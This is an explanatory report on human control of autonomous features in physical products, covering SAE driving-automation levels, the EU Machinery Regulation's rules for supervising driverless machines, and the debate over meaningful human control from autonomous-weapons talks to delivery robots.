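# Human control of autonomous features in physical products: the safeguards regulators have proposed and why control is hard to verify

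## What is an autonomous feature, and how can a person control one?

An autonomous feature is a function of a physical product that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each action. Robot mowers that find their own way around a lawn, driverless tractors, and cars that hold their lane and their distance from the car in front all have such features. Regulators want someone to remain in control of these products, and they have asked makers for safeguards such as stop functions, supervisors, driver monitoring and data recorders. This goal is usually called meaningful human control, which means that a person's involvement actually affects what the system does and makes it fair to hold someone responsible for it.

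The two recurring questions about human control are what it must consist of and how anyone would check that it exists. An inspector can quickly find a stop button, but it is much harder to find out whether the person beside the button would press it in time.

### Autonomous, automated and automatic

Many machines run unattended without being autonomous in this sense. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, report that the literature usually keeps "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. They add that many real machines fall along a spectrum.

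Learning is a poor dividing line for everyday products, though, because a mower can steer around a child's toy by fixed rules without anyone directing it. It is more useful to look at the three factors that, according to Firlej and Taeihagh, move a machine along the spectrum: how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how it handles the operational decisions its task requires. A mower that runs back and forth for an hour and halts when something presses its bumper is near the automatic end, while one that maps the garden, plans a route and goes around obstacles is further from it. A tractor that follows a pre-drawn line while the farmer watches from the cab is automated. If the cab is empty and the tractor itself decides whether the shape ahead is a branch or a deer, it has an autonomous feature.

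The definition is more exact for cars. The standard vocabulary is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, a voluntary document from an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. It counts a system as driving automation if the system performs part of the driving task on a sustained basis, responding to outside events as they happen. A system that steers continuously to stay in the lane qualifies. Plain cruise control does not, because it holds its speed whatever the traffic does. Lane-keeping assistance that nudges the wheel once as the car drifts does not qualify either, because the help is momentary.

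The same document avoids the word "autonomous". SAE International objects that the word hides how much a vehicle may depend on communication with outside entities, and that in law autonomy means self-governance, which no driving system has. Both objections are fair, but the word now appears in legislation, and it is less misleading when it describes one function rather than a whole vehicle.

### Ways of exercising control

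SAE International also strongly discourages casual use of the word "control", because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by it, and because saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. Anyone who uses the word should therefore say which of at least five kinds of control they mean.

A person can set the task and its limits before the product moves. The owner marks the edge of the lawn, the farmer picks the field, and the driver chooses when to switch the feature on. This kind of control doesn't require quick reactions, but it depends on the product staying within the limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require this from 20 January 2027 for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term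 it doesn't define but uses for behaviour that machine learning produces or alters. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space.

A person can also approve an action that the system proposes. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. Approval sometimes gives a person strong control, but it can become a habit. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". The same argument applies to products other than weapons.

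Watching and intervening is the kind of control most drivers know. The person lets the feature run, notices when it goes wrong and corrects it. In a car that steers itself within its lane, the driver has to do this continuously. Supervising farm machinery can take less constant attention. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a note from the European association of farm machinery makers, describes a supervisor who receives information and alerts from an autonomous machine and can stop and restart it.

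A person can also control a product by stopping it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require a control that brings a machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Most machines will also need an emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them. A product can also be designed to move only while a person keeps acting. In one of SAE International's parking examples, the driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. When a dog runs into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. Dropping the fob would also stop the car, whereas a machine with an ordinary stop button keeps running if the person does nothing.

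Finally, people can control a product through its design. Engineers decide what it may do and can change that later through updates. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, meaning the trust one can place in a system's performance. They distinguish it from direct control, which concerns how far the system depends on a human and whether an operator can override it. They found that two US departments took different approaches. In a 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", to be secured largely through design, testing and training. In its AV 3.0 policy document, the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver.

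Control by design can also restrict the user. The European Union will require that people can correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe. But it will also require makers to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often compress all this into a phrase about a loop. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which military writers break into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without them, as with the remote assistant and the empty bag. A person is on the loop when the cycle runs by itself while they watch and can break in. A person is out of the loop when the product completes the cycle with nobody watching, or with nobody able to step in before it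 acts. (Psychologists use the last phrase differently, for someone who is supposed to be watching and has lost track of what the machine is doing.)

One product can be in several of these places at once, because it performs several functions. Firlej and Taeihagh show this with weapons, whose functions they divide into triggering, targeting, navigation and mobility. Some precision-guided munitions fly and trigger themselves but do not choose their targets. A Samsung sentry gun finds targets autonomously through motion detectors, but its triggering, navigation and mobility are not autonomous.

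Asking whether a driverless tractor "has a human in the loop" is useful only if the question specifies a function. Suppose the tractor steers along the rows without reporting each correction, alerts a supervisor when it meets an obstacle, and restarts only after the supervisor confirms. The supervisor is out of the loop for steering, on the loop for obstacles, and in the loop for restarting.

### Driving levels, operating conditions and safe states

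This function-by-function analysis is most developed for cars. SAE International sorts driving features into six levels according to how the driving is divided between the person and the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails or conditions change | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
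| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback user | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Regulators and carmakers commonly call Level 2 "driver assistance", but the standard gives that name to Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and engineers call it an automated driving system, or ADS.

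A Level 2 driver must supervise all the time. At Level 3, the person becomes a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, the system maintains safety even if the person is asleep. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, explains that at Level 3 you must drive when prompted in order to maintain safety, while at Level 4 you must do so only to reach your destination.

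More automation can leave the occupant with less power to intervene. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the user asks. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging, and its maker may bar the occupant from taking over at all to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International treats this as a legitimate design choice. This is one reason why the requirements for human control cannot be the same for every product.

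Levels apply to individual features, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam system. Makers assign the levels, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify the level of an ADS feature, because the level expresses what the maker intended. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still classified as the fallback user. A feature's level therefore indicates the role its maker planned for a person, but not whether the person is performing that role.

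The "limited conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (place, speed, weather, time of day, traffic) for which a maker has designed a feature. One example in the standard is a vehicle that works only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain matters at least as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a far harder task. Level 3 and 4 features must also detect the edge of their domain and not operate beyond it. The definitions don't include this requirement for Levels 1 and 2, so the driver has to judge where the domain ends. The idea is easy to apply to a mower's lawn or a tractor's field.

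A safe state is the condition a product should reach when it can no longer operate safely, whether because it has reached the edge of its domain or because it has broken down inside it. The product might be stopped, landed or parked. For cars, SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. The term covers pulling onto the shoulder, driving back to the depot and stopping in the lane, although these pose very different risks to the driver behind.

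### Three routes to market

Before a product goes on sale, someone has to declare that it meets the rules. Who declares this, and on what evidence, varies by product and country.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, does not approve vehicles in advance, and the law makes manufacturers responsible for certification (NHTSA, *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, 2016). NHTSA has run its own compliance tests on certified vehicles since 1968. But in a Federal Register notice, NHTSA (2020) confirmed that its official test procedures govern only its own tests, and that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that the procedures will work on them. A company can therefore lawfully certify a vehicle that NHTSA cannot test with its usual procedures.

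Under EU type approval, authorities verify that a vehicle complies with technical requirements before its maker may sell it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. Many of these requirements are UN Regulations that the EU has made mandatory. Some newer rules for automated driving also call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use.

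The EU takes a middle course with machinery, called conformity assessment, which Mahler (2024) describes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. The law sets essential health and safety requirements without dictating technical solutions. The maker assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the requirements and affixes the CE mark. If the maker follows the official harmonised standards, the law presumes that the machine complies. For some categories, an independent assessor called a "notified body" must examine the product or the maker's quality system. Mahler notes that robots nearly always count as machinery, although the Regulation never uses the word "robot".

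The Machinery Regulation leaves out cars, farm tractors that fall under type-approval law, and many household appliances, which come under separate EU laws on electrical and radio equipment. It does cover road vehicles that no type-approval law covers, and machinery mounted on a tractor. Two driverless machines working in the same field may therefore fall under different laws.

Most machinery makers will do the assessment alone. The legislators reasoned in the preamble to the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is best placed to do it. Mahler names autonomous mobile machinery among the technologies for which notified bodies are crucial, but the Regulation's list of products that need a notified body has no category for it. The list does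 include machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. If learned software plans a field robot's route but a conventional sensor triggers its emergency stop, the learned software alone does not make a notified body necessary.

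## What makes human control "meaningful"?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons coined the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2013 paper on British policy towards unmanned systems, Article 36, a disarmament group in London, asked the government to commit to such control "over individual attacks". By May 2014 diplomats were using the phrase at UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and engage targets without human intervention.

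The phrase's meaning was loose from the start. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, shows in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the 2013 paper used the phrase in two ways, as a standard for every attack and as a way to distinguish the "fully autonomous" weapons that Britain should promise not to develop. The vagueness later became deliberate. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that the word "meaningful" is mainly a sign that governments still have to agree on a definition.

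### The person who only presses the button

Roff and Moyes assume that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. They also assume that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

In a civilian version, one supervisor might oversee twenty delivery robots. Whenever a robot halts, the supervisor is prompted to let it continue and presses "yes" without looking at the camera picture. Each press causes a robot to move, so the supervisor is technically in the loop, but adds only a short delay and someone to name in an accident report. The robots would move the same way if the company replaced the supervisor with a timer.

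Roff and Moyes list what a person needs for meaningful control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that the person knows what pressing the button will do. The person needs accurate information about the aim, the machine and the surroundings, and has to act while that information is still current. A human, or another system or process, must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Because much of this happens long before or after anyone presses the button, Roff and Moyes spread control across design and training, the attack itself and the inquiry that follows.

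### "Control" or "judgment"?

The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control", and its 2012 directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Lieber Institute, American officials have argued that focusing on control would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". They also say that no single level of human judgment suits every situation and that computers may perform some functions better than people.

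The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters because a commander can exercise judgment once, by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour, and then leave the weapon to operate alone. "Control" suggests that someone stays in charge of the weapon afterwards. That isn't possible with some weapons; Zamani notes that certain munitions select a target after activation and cannot return. Remote control can also fail, as it often did with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. Still, "appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful", and it gives governments more room to decide that the appropriate level of human involvement while a weapon operates is zero.

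A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General lists what governments that prefer the term "control" say it requires. They want people to have enough information about the weapon and its setting, and to exercise whatever judgment the laws of war require. People should also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, restrict how long, where and on what scale it operates, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with engineering features and ignores the differences between a munition and a system that plans operations. The list fits a robot mower better than a missile, since limits on area and time, a change of task and an off switch are ordinary features of a mower.

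The UN talks had not settled the question by December 2026. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". More than 70 states now support that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

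The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. An EJIL: Talk! commentary published the following month, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed an anonymously sourced account that, in the final 15 hours of negotiation, American and Russian diplomats deleted wording that required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. If the account is right, the deletion removed two of the qualities on Roff and Moyes's list. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress made.

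The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for those treaty negotiations, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs such weapons. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a binding text, though JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting one or open to negotiating one. The Red Cross still uses the original phrase, which appears in the full title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026),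 a statement from three days before the conference closed.

### Tracking and tracing

Without waiting for the diplomats, civilian researchers have applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to automated cars, truck platoons, surgical robots and smart homes. Much of this work builds on a 2018 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits them with introducing the concept, but traces the term to Article 36.

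Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is their own. The Delft version turns this into two conditions for a machine and the people around it, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state roughly as follows:

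- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects in the world.

A system responds to a reason, or "tracks" it, if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but is unaffected by humidity. The comparison suggests testing whether the system's behaviour changes when only the relevant reason changes, and stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. The system doesn't have to understand the reason to track it.

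The tracing condition requires a person with the right kind of understanding. Someone who supervises an automated vehicle without knowing the traffic rules would not satisfy it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) adds that the person must be able to act, and must realise that others may hold them morally responsible for what the system does.

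### A robot on the kerb ramp

An invented case illustrates the conditions. A delivery robot waits on the sloped part of the kerb to cross a road. When the pedestrian light turns green, a wheelchair user starts across from the other side. The robot detects someone ahead and stays still, as it does for any obstacle. The wheelchair user needs the slope to get off the road, so they are stuck in front of the robot when the traffic starts to move.

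The robot has responded to one good reason, avoiding collisions with people, but not to the wheelchair user's need for the ramp. It would have done the same thing if the person crossing had been on foot and able to step up anywhere along the kerb, even though the reasons for moving would have been much weaker. It therefore fails the tracking condition here, and a stop button would not help because the robot has already stopped.

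The tracing condition also fails, because it requires at least one person with both the technical and the moral understanding, and here that knowledge is split between two people. The engineer who wrote the waiting rule never thought about ramps, and the company's accessibility adviser, who knows all about ramps, has never heard of the rule. The remote supervisor could drive the robot off the ramp, but the screen shows only "waiting at crossing", which is a normal status.

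A product can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the engineer had warned a manager about ramps and the manager had launched the robots anyway. The manager would have understood the risk and could fairly be held responsible for it, but the robot would still block the ramp. Or suppose the robot's learned software made it back away from wheelchair users because of a pattern in its training data that nobody at the company had noticed. The robot would track the right reason, but nobody would understand why or know when it might stop.

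### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group of engineers, philosophers and designers, proposed four properties that a design team can work on. The right-hand column applies them to the kerb ramp.

| Property | What it requires | On the kerb ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Makers define where the product ought to operate as well as where it can, and keep it within those limits | The robot can wait on a ramp but ought not to |
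| Compatible representations | People and machine have matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | The screen shows a routine wait while someone is stuck in the road |
| Ability and authority | The people responsible have both the means and the permission to influence the product | The supervisor may move the robot but lacks the information to know when |
| Explicit links to human decisions | Decision-makers know their responsibility, and records connect each outcome to their decisions | Nobody can find out who approved the waiting rule |

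The first property adds moral limits to the technical conditions in the operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which can injure a person but should only be used to hit nails. The moral limits of a car are harder to define because they might have to cover safety, travel time and the independence of older people, which can conflict.

The third property includes a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human–machine systems, which one can write as an ordering:

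ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A car that sounds an alarm at the last second leaves the driver with full authority but very little ability to control the car. Finding out how much ability real drivers have takes experiments, but this principle at least identifies what to measure.

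The paper acknowledges that the fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, because it requires links that someone can inspect. It treats all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. Each is also a matter of degree, and the paper sets no threshold. A regulator could use the list to ask a maker better questions, but not to decide whether a product passes.

Calvert's 2025 framework starts from the people involved and arranges them by their distance from the product's operation. It draws on research into weapons, automated driving and healthcare. The user and the product are at the centre, where they share control or hand it back and forth, and a remote supervisor is at the edge of this inner group. Designers, manufacturers and trainers are further out, and regulators and society are furthest away. Calvert calls control near the centre "proximal" and control from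 further out "distal". Both kinds of control can improve over time. Users and some software learn from experience, while designers and regulators change the product deliberately through updates, training or new rules.

To apply the framework, an analyst identifies the parts of the system and the people who can influence each part. The analyst then follows the chain of control, checks what each person knows and can do, looks for backups in case someone fails, and asks where human reasons enter the design. For the delivery robot, the chain would run from the supervisor to the engineer to whichever authority allows robots on the pavement. Calvert also wants a broad range of stakeholders involved in design and evaluation. For the robot, these would clearly include wheelchair users.

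The framework handles tracing better than tracking, which Calvert concedes is harder to capture because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The analysis can identify who could influence the robot, but only a test could show whether the robot would move off the ramp.

### Control by people who are not there

If designers and regulators can exercise control, the person nearest the product may not need to. Merel Ekelhof has argued that human control of a weapon does not require a direct link to it, because many people take part in military decisions. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini call one version of this "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to an operational box. A robot mower with a marked boundary works in much the same way.

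Mary Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" of the machines and those who deploy them, because people make mistakes when they work with automation and machines outperform them at some tasks. Calvert replies that certification is a form of human control, because the certifier is one of the people who understand the system and are accountable for it. This argument is persuasive only if certifiers can predict how a product will behave, and Calvert acknowledges that engineers have no established way to rigorously test such systems for errors.

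Baum and colleagues argue for control in advance, using the example of an AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence. The agent would be pointless if the researcher approved every message, but reviewing only overall patterns might reveal harm too late. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge specify beforehand what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back. The person then inspects what happened and revises the instructions. A company with a hundred delivery robots could do something similar by requiring a robot to call a supervisor whenever someone stays in front of it for five seconds. The company would lose this control, however, if nobody read the robots' records.

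### Whose reasons count?

People can disagree about which reasons are "relevant" under the tracking condition. At the kerb, the customer wants a hot meal, the company wants to avoid collisions, and the wheelchair user wants to get out of the road.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by their distance from the action. An intention to brake now is a proximal reason, and a plan to arrive home safely is a distal one. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every proximal reason for slowing or merging and still fail to follow the driver's broader plan. The distinction is more helpful when one person's reasons conflict than when the conflicting reasons belong to different people.

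Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against an action whether or not they motivate anyone. The wheelchair user's need would then count even if nobody at the company cared about it. But Veluwenkamp acknowledges that if a reason applies to everyone equally, tracking it does not show who controls the system or who should answer for it.

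Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role determines which reasons apply to them. A confidentiality rule, for example, binds a researcher as a member of an institution. In the same way, a duty to keep ramps clear would bind the delivery company as an operator on a public pavement. They accept that the theory therefore applies only where someone has a suitable role. It also means bystanders count only through other people's duties towards them, which protects them but gives them no control. For products sold to the public, the most practical answer is probably for legislators to decide which reasons take priority, so that neither the buyer nor the maker can put convenience ahead of a bystander's safety.

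Even a clear answer would not guarantee good behaviour. If a company instructed its robots to hold the ramp to save twenty seconds per delivery, a robot that did so would be tracking the company's reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that a system can be under some people's meaningful control and still produce results that society finds unacceptable.

### Control when nobody can intervene

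Read literally, the two conditions do not require that anyone be able to step in. An airbag inflates before anyone could stop it, yet it seems to satisfy both. It seems to meet the tracking condition because it responds to a severe crash and ignores a pothole, and the tracing condition because its engineers understand how it works and what it can do to a passenger. Calvert describes meaningful human control as something people can have without being in operational control.

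Other accounts are stricter. The 2024 UN list includes the ability to interrupt or deactivate a weapon, and the Delft group's third property includes a reasonable way to overrule the system. The stricter view is more convincing for products that move among the public. Engineers can thoroughly study the essentially single decision an airbag makes, but a delivery robot will meet situations its designers did not foresee. In those situations, a person who can move the robot may be the only one able to act on reasons the designers had not considered. Baum and colleagues also keep live intervention as a complement to control in advance.

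Cummings's point still applies, because a person who steps in may do worse than the machine. How much live control a product needs therefore depends on how varied its surroundings are and how well people perform when they step in.

### Blaming the nearest person

The person with the last chance to intervene is also the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" and developed the idea in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing emergency, but much of the later discussion focused on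 the pilots' errors.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that could easily create such a zone. Its maker advertises its autonomous features, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and does not monitor their attention, yet requires them to stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds. If the alarm comes too late, the driver has the authority to prevent a crash but not the ability. Under the group's ordering, the driver's responsibility should shrink to match that limited ability, and those who exerted more control should bear more. The group says explicitly that the people involved should not be made scapegoats.

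The tracing condition could make matters worse without that ordering. It requires at least one person who understands the system, and a company might try to meet it by sending the supervisor on a course and putting their name on a form. The ordering prevents this only if someone checks what the supervisor can actually do.

Baum and colleagues place responsibility earlier, with whoever sets the terms on which a system acts. That person must answer for what the system does, even without being at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. This would shift attention from a robot's supervisor to the managers who decided how it should operate. With a household product, though, the buyer may be the one who sets the terms, often by choosing from only a few settings. Holding the buyer answerable without fault would be unfair unless the rule that responsibility must not exceed authority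 also applied.

Roff and Moyes want the organisations that produce a system to be accountable, as well as the individuals who use it. Assigning accountability is difficult when a sensor supplier, a software team and an operator have all contributed to an accident. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. To address it, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose logging decisions about design, policy and use, which would give an investigator people to question besides the supervisor.

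## What must robots, machines and household products let a person do?

From 20 January 2027, driverless mobile machines sold in the EU must generally be unable to operate without a working link to a human supervisor. This rule is in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The directive assumes that every mobile machine has a driver, who may sit on it, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. The Regulation adds requirements for driverless machines, including what a supervisor must be able to see and do.

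The Regulation requires makers to remove hazards through design first, then add protective devices against the hazards that remain, and only then turn to warnings and training, so the supervisor is not the main safeguard. Predictable human mistakes must not create danger. These requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art cannot meet one, the maker only has to come as close to it as possible. That exception could matter a good deal for learned software, because the Regulation sets no figure for how reliably a machine must recognise a person.

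### A driverless tractor and a public footpath

Suppose a farmer buys a driverless tractor to pull a seed drill. Its software, trained on pictures to recognise people, stops the tractor when it detects someone ahead. The farmer supervises it from the farm office with a tablet. A public footpath crosses the field.

The Machinery Regulation excludes type-approved farm tractors, but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers driverless ones. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) applies the Regulation's definition of "autonomous mobile machinery" to driverless farm machines, including a tractor with its implement. If KAN is right, the farmer's tractor must meet the requirements below.

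KAN is a commission in which German employers, employees, governments and accident insurers agree on positions on workplace safety standards. It expects autonomous farm machines to reduce workers' exposure to dust, heat, pesticides and vibration. It also expects them to prevent many of the falls that happen when people climb on and off. Such falls account for at least half of all accidents on manually operated farm machinery.

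Under the Regulation, a mobile machine is autonomous if it has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, within its travel and working area, without an operator's permanent interaction. Mahler points out that this definition is narrow because it concerns only safety functions. A tractor that steers itself but needs someone in the cab to brake for pedestrians would not qualify.

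The Regulation lets makers protect people from such a machine by enclosing its working zone with guards or protective devices, or by fitting it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The maker's risk assessment determines which is necessary, and some machines will need both. The farmer can't fence off a public footpath, so the tractor has to detect people.

An inspector can easily check whether a tractor has sensors, but the Regulation doesn't specify how far away they must detect a walker, how often they may miss one or how to test them. KAN is more specific. It wants makers to assume that the public can enter the danger zone, and to allow for changes in the zone, such as a second machine driving in. It says detection must be reliable enough for children and people with impaired abilities as well as trained workers, and it considers today's driver-assistance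 sensors inadequate for this. It also wants tests with dummies that represent adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying down. Such tests could show, for example, that a sensor that detects an upright adult in a reflective vest misses a child lying in the crop.

KAN also wants the safety system to recognise what the tractor is towing. A seed drill may be wider than the tractor and have its own dangerous parts, so a tractor that is safe alone may be unsafe with the drill attached. If the system finds the combination unsafe, it should prevent the tractor from moving off. The Regulation requires only that the movements of a machine and its towed equipment not endanger anyone.

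### What the supervisor sees and may do

The Regulation calls the link between the tractor and the tablet a "supervisory function". Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III requires the link to give the farmer a complete and accurate view of how the tractor is operating and moving and whether it is safely positioned. It must also alert the farmer to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. But if the software fails to recognise a child in the crop, it will neither stop the tractor nor warn the farmer.

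The supervisory function may let the farmer do only three things: stop the tractor, start it, and move it to a safe position and a safe state. The farmer cannot use it to steer around a fallen branch and carry on sowing. To offer that, a maker would have to meet the separate rules for remote-controlled machinery, which treat the person steering as a driver.

Even these three actions may be available only while the farmer can see the tractor's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and while the protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a tractor, but read literally it also applies to stopping one. If mud covers the camera, the tablet would have to disable its stop command when the farmer most needs it.

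The legislators can hardly have intended that, and other clauses reduce the danger. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command themselves, and a lost connection must not create a hazard. But a maker who follows section 3.2.4 to the letter would build a worse tractor than one who ignores part of it. (Sometimes stopping is itself the dangerous choice, which is a separate problem.)

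The ordinary rules on stop buttons do not settle the matter either, because the section that requires a stop control and an emergency stop does not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". Instead, the Regulation requires that "the driver" be able to slow and stop the machine, and this tractor has no driver. On a strict reading, a walker who sees the tractor heading for a child might find no outside button to stop it, unless the maker's risk assessment led to one. The general stopping rules would still apply to the seed drill's own moving parts.

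The farmer cannot override the tractor's safety functions. The tractor's control system must perform them by itself even when someone gives orders remotely, so if the farmer presses "start" while a walker is standing in front, the tractor must stay where it is. This protects the walker from the farmer's mistake, but if the software takes a tall thistle for a person, the farmer may have to walk out to the field.

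### When nobody is supervising

The tractor must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This guarantees less human control than it appears to, because the Regulation defines the function as a device for remote, "non permanent" surveillance. The requirement therefore applies to the device, so if the farmer goes to lunch and leaves the tablet switched on, the function is arguably still active and the tractor may keep sowing.

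The rules for remote-controlled machines are stricter. They must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if they receive no validation signal within a set time. Section 3.2.4 requires no similar signal from the supervisor of an autonomous machine. The difference is defensible because an autonomous machine is supposed to keep people safe without constant attention, but it allows a maker to comply without checking that the supervisor is awake.

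The Regulation does not set how many tractors one person may supervise, how quickly that person must answer an alert, or what training they need. Mahler notes that it leaves the staffing of supervision to other laws, technical standards and user instructions. Even the duty to provide a supervisory function applies only "where relevant", and the Regulation doesn't specify when that is.

Other clauses discourage designs that need constant watching. Makers must avoid both "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work pace set by the machine. They must adapt the controls to the people likely to use them and, for some learning machines, communicate what the machine is about to do and why. These clauses protect "the operator", whom the Regulation defines separately from the supervisor, so it is debatable whether they cover a farmer supervising a machine from a tablet. De Koning (2025),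 in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, interprets the new requirements as turning operators into supervisors who intervene when something happens.

De Koning, who studied off-road machinery at Tampere University, has proposed a way to decide how much a machine may depend on that intervention. It sorts machines into five levels of controllability, based on how well the machine can detect and respond to a hazard, given how long a person takes to react. If the tractor would reach a walker in two seconds and the farmer needs ten to pick up the tablet and understand the picture, the maker could not rely on the farmer to prevent the collision, and the tractor would have to do so alone. De Koning acknowledges that the method's effectiveness is not yet known, and also wants research on how long-term supervision affects people's well-being.

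### Limits, records and corrections for machines that learn

Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". It is unclear whether these include the farmer's tractor, whose software learned to recognise people before the sale and does not change in the field. The Regulation requires makers to assess risks from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests a machine that keeps changing after the sale. But Mahler cites the preamble's reasons for the stricter rules, including dependence on data and opacity, and both remain after learning has stopped. If the definition excludes software that no longer learns, none of the three duties will apply to many products built with machine learning.

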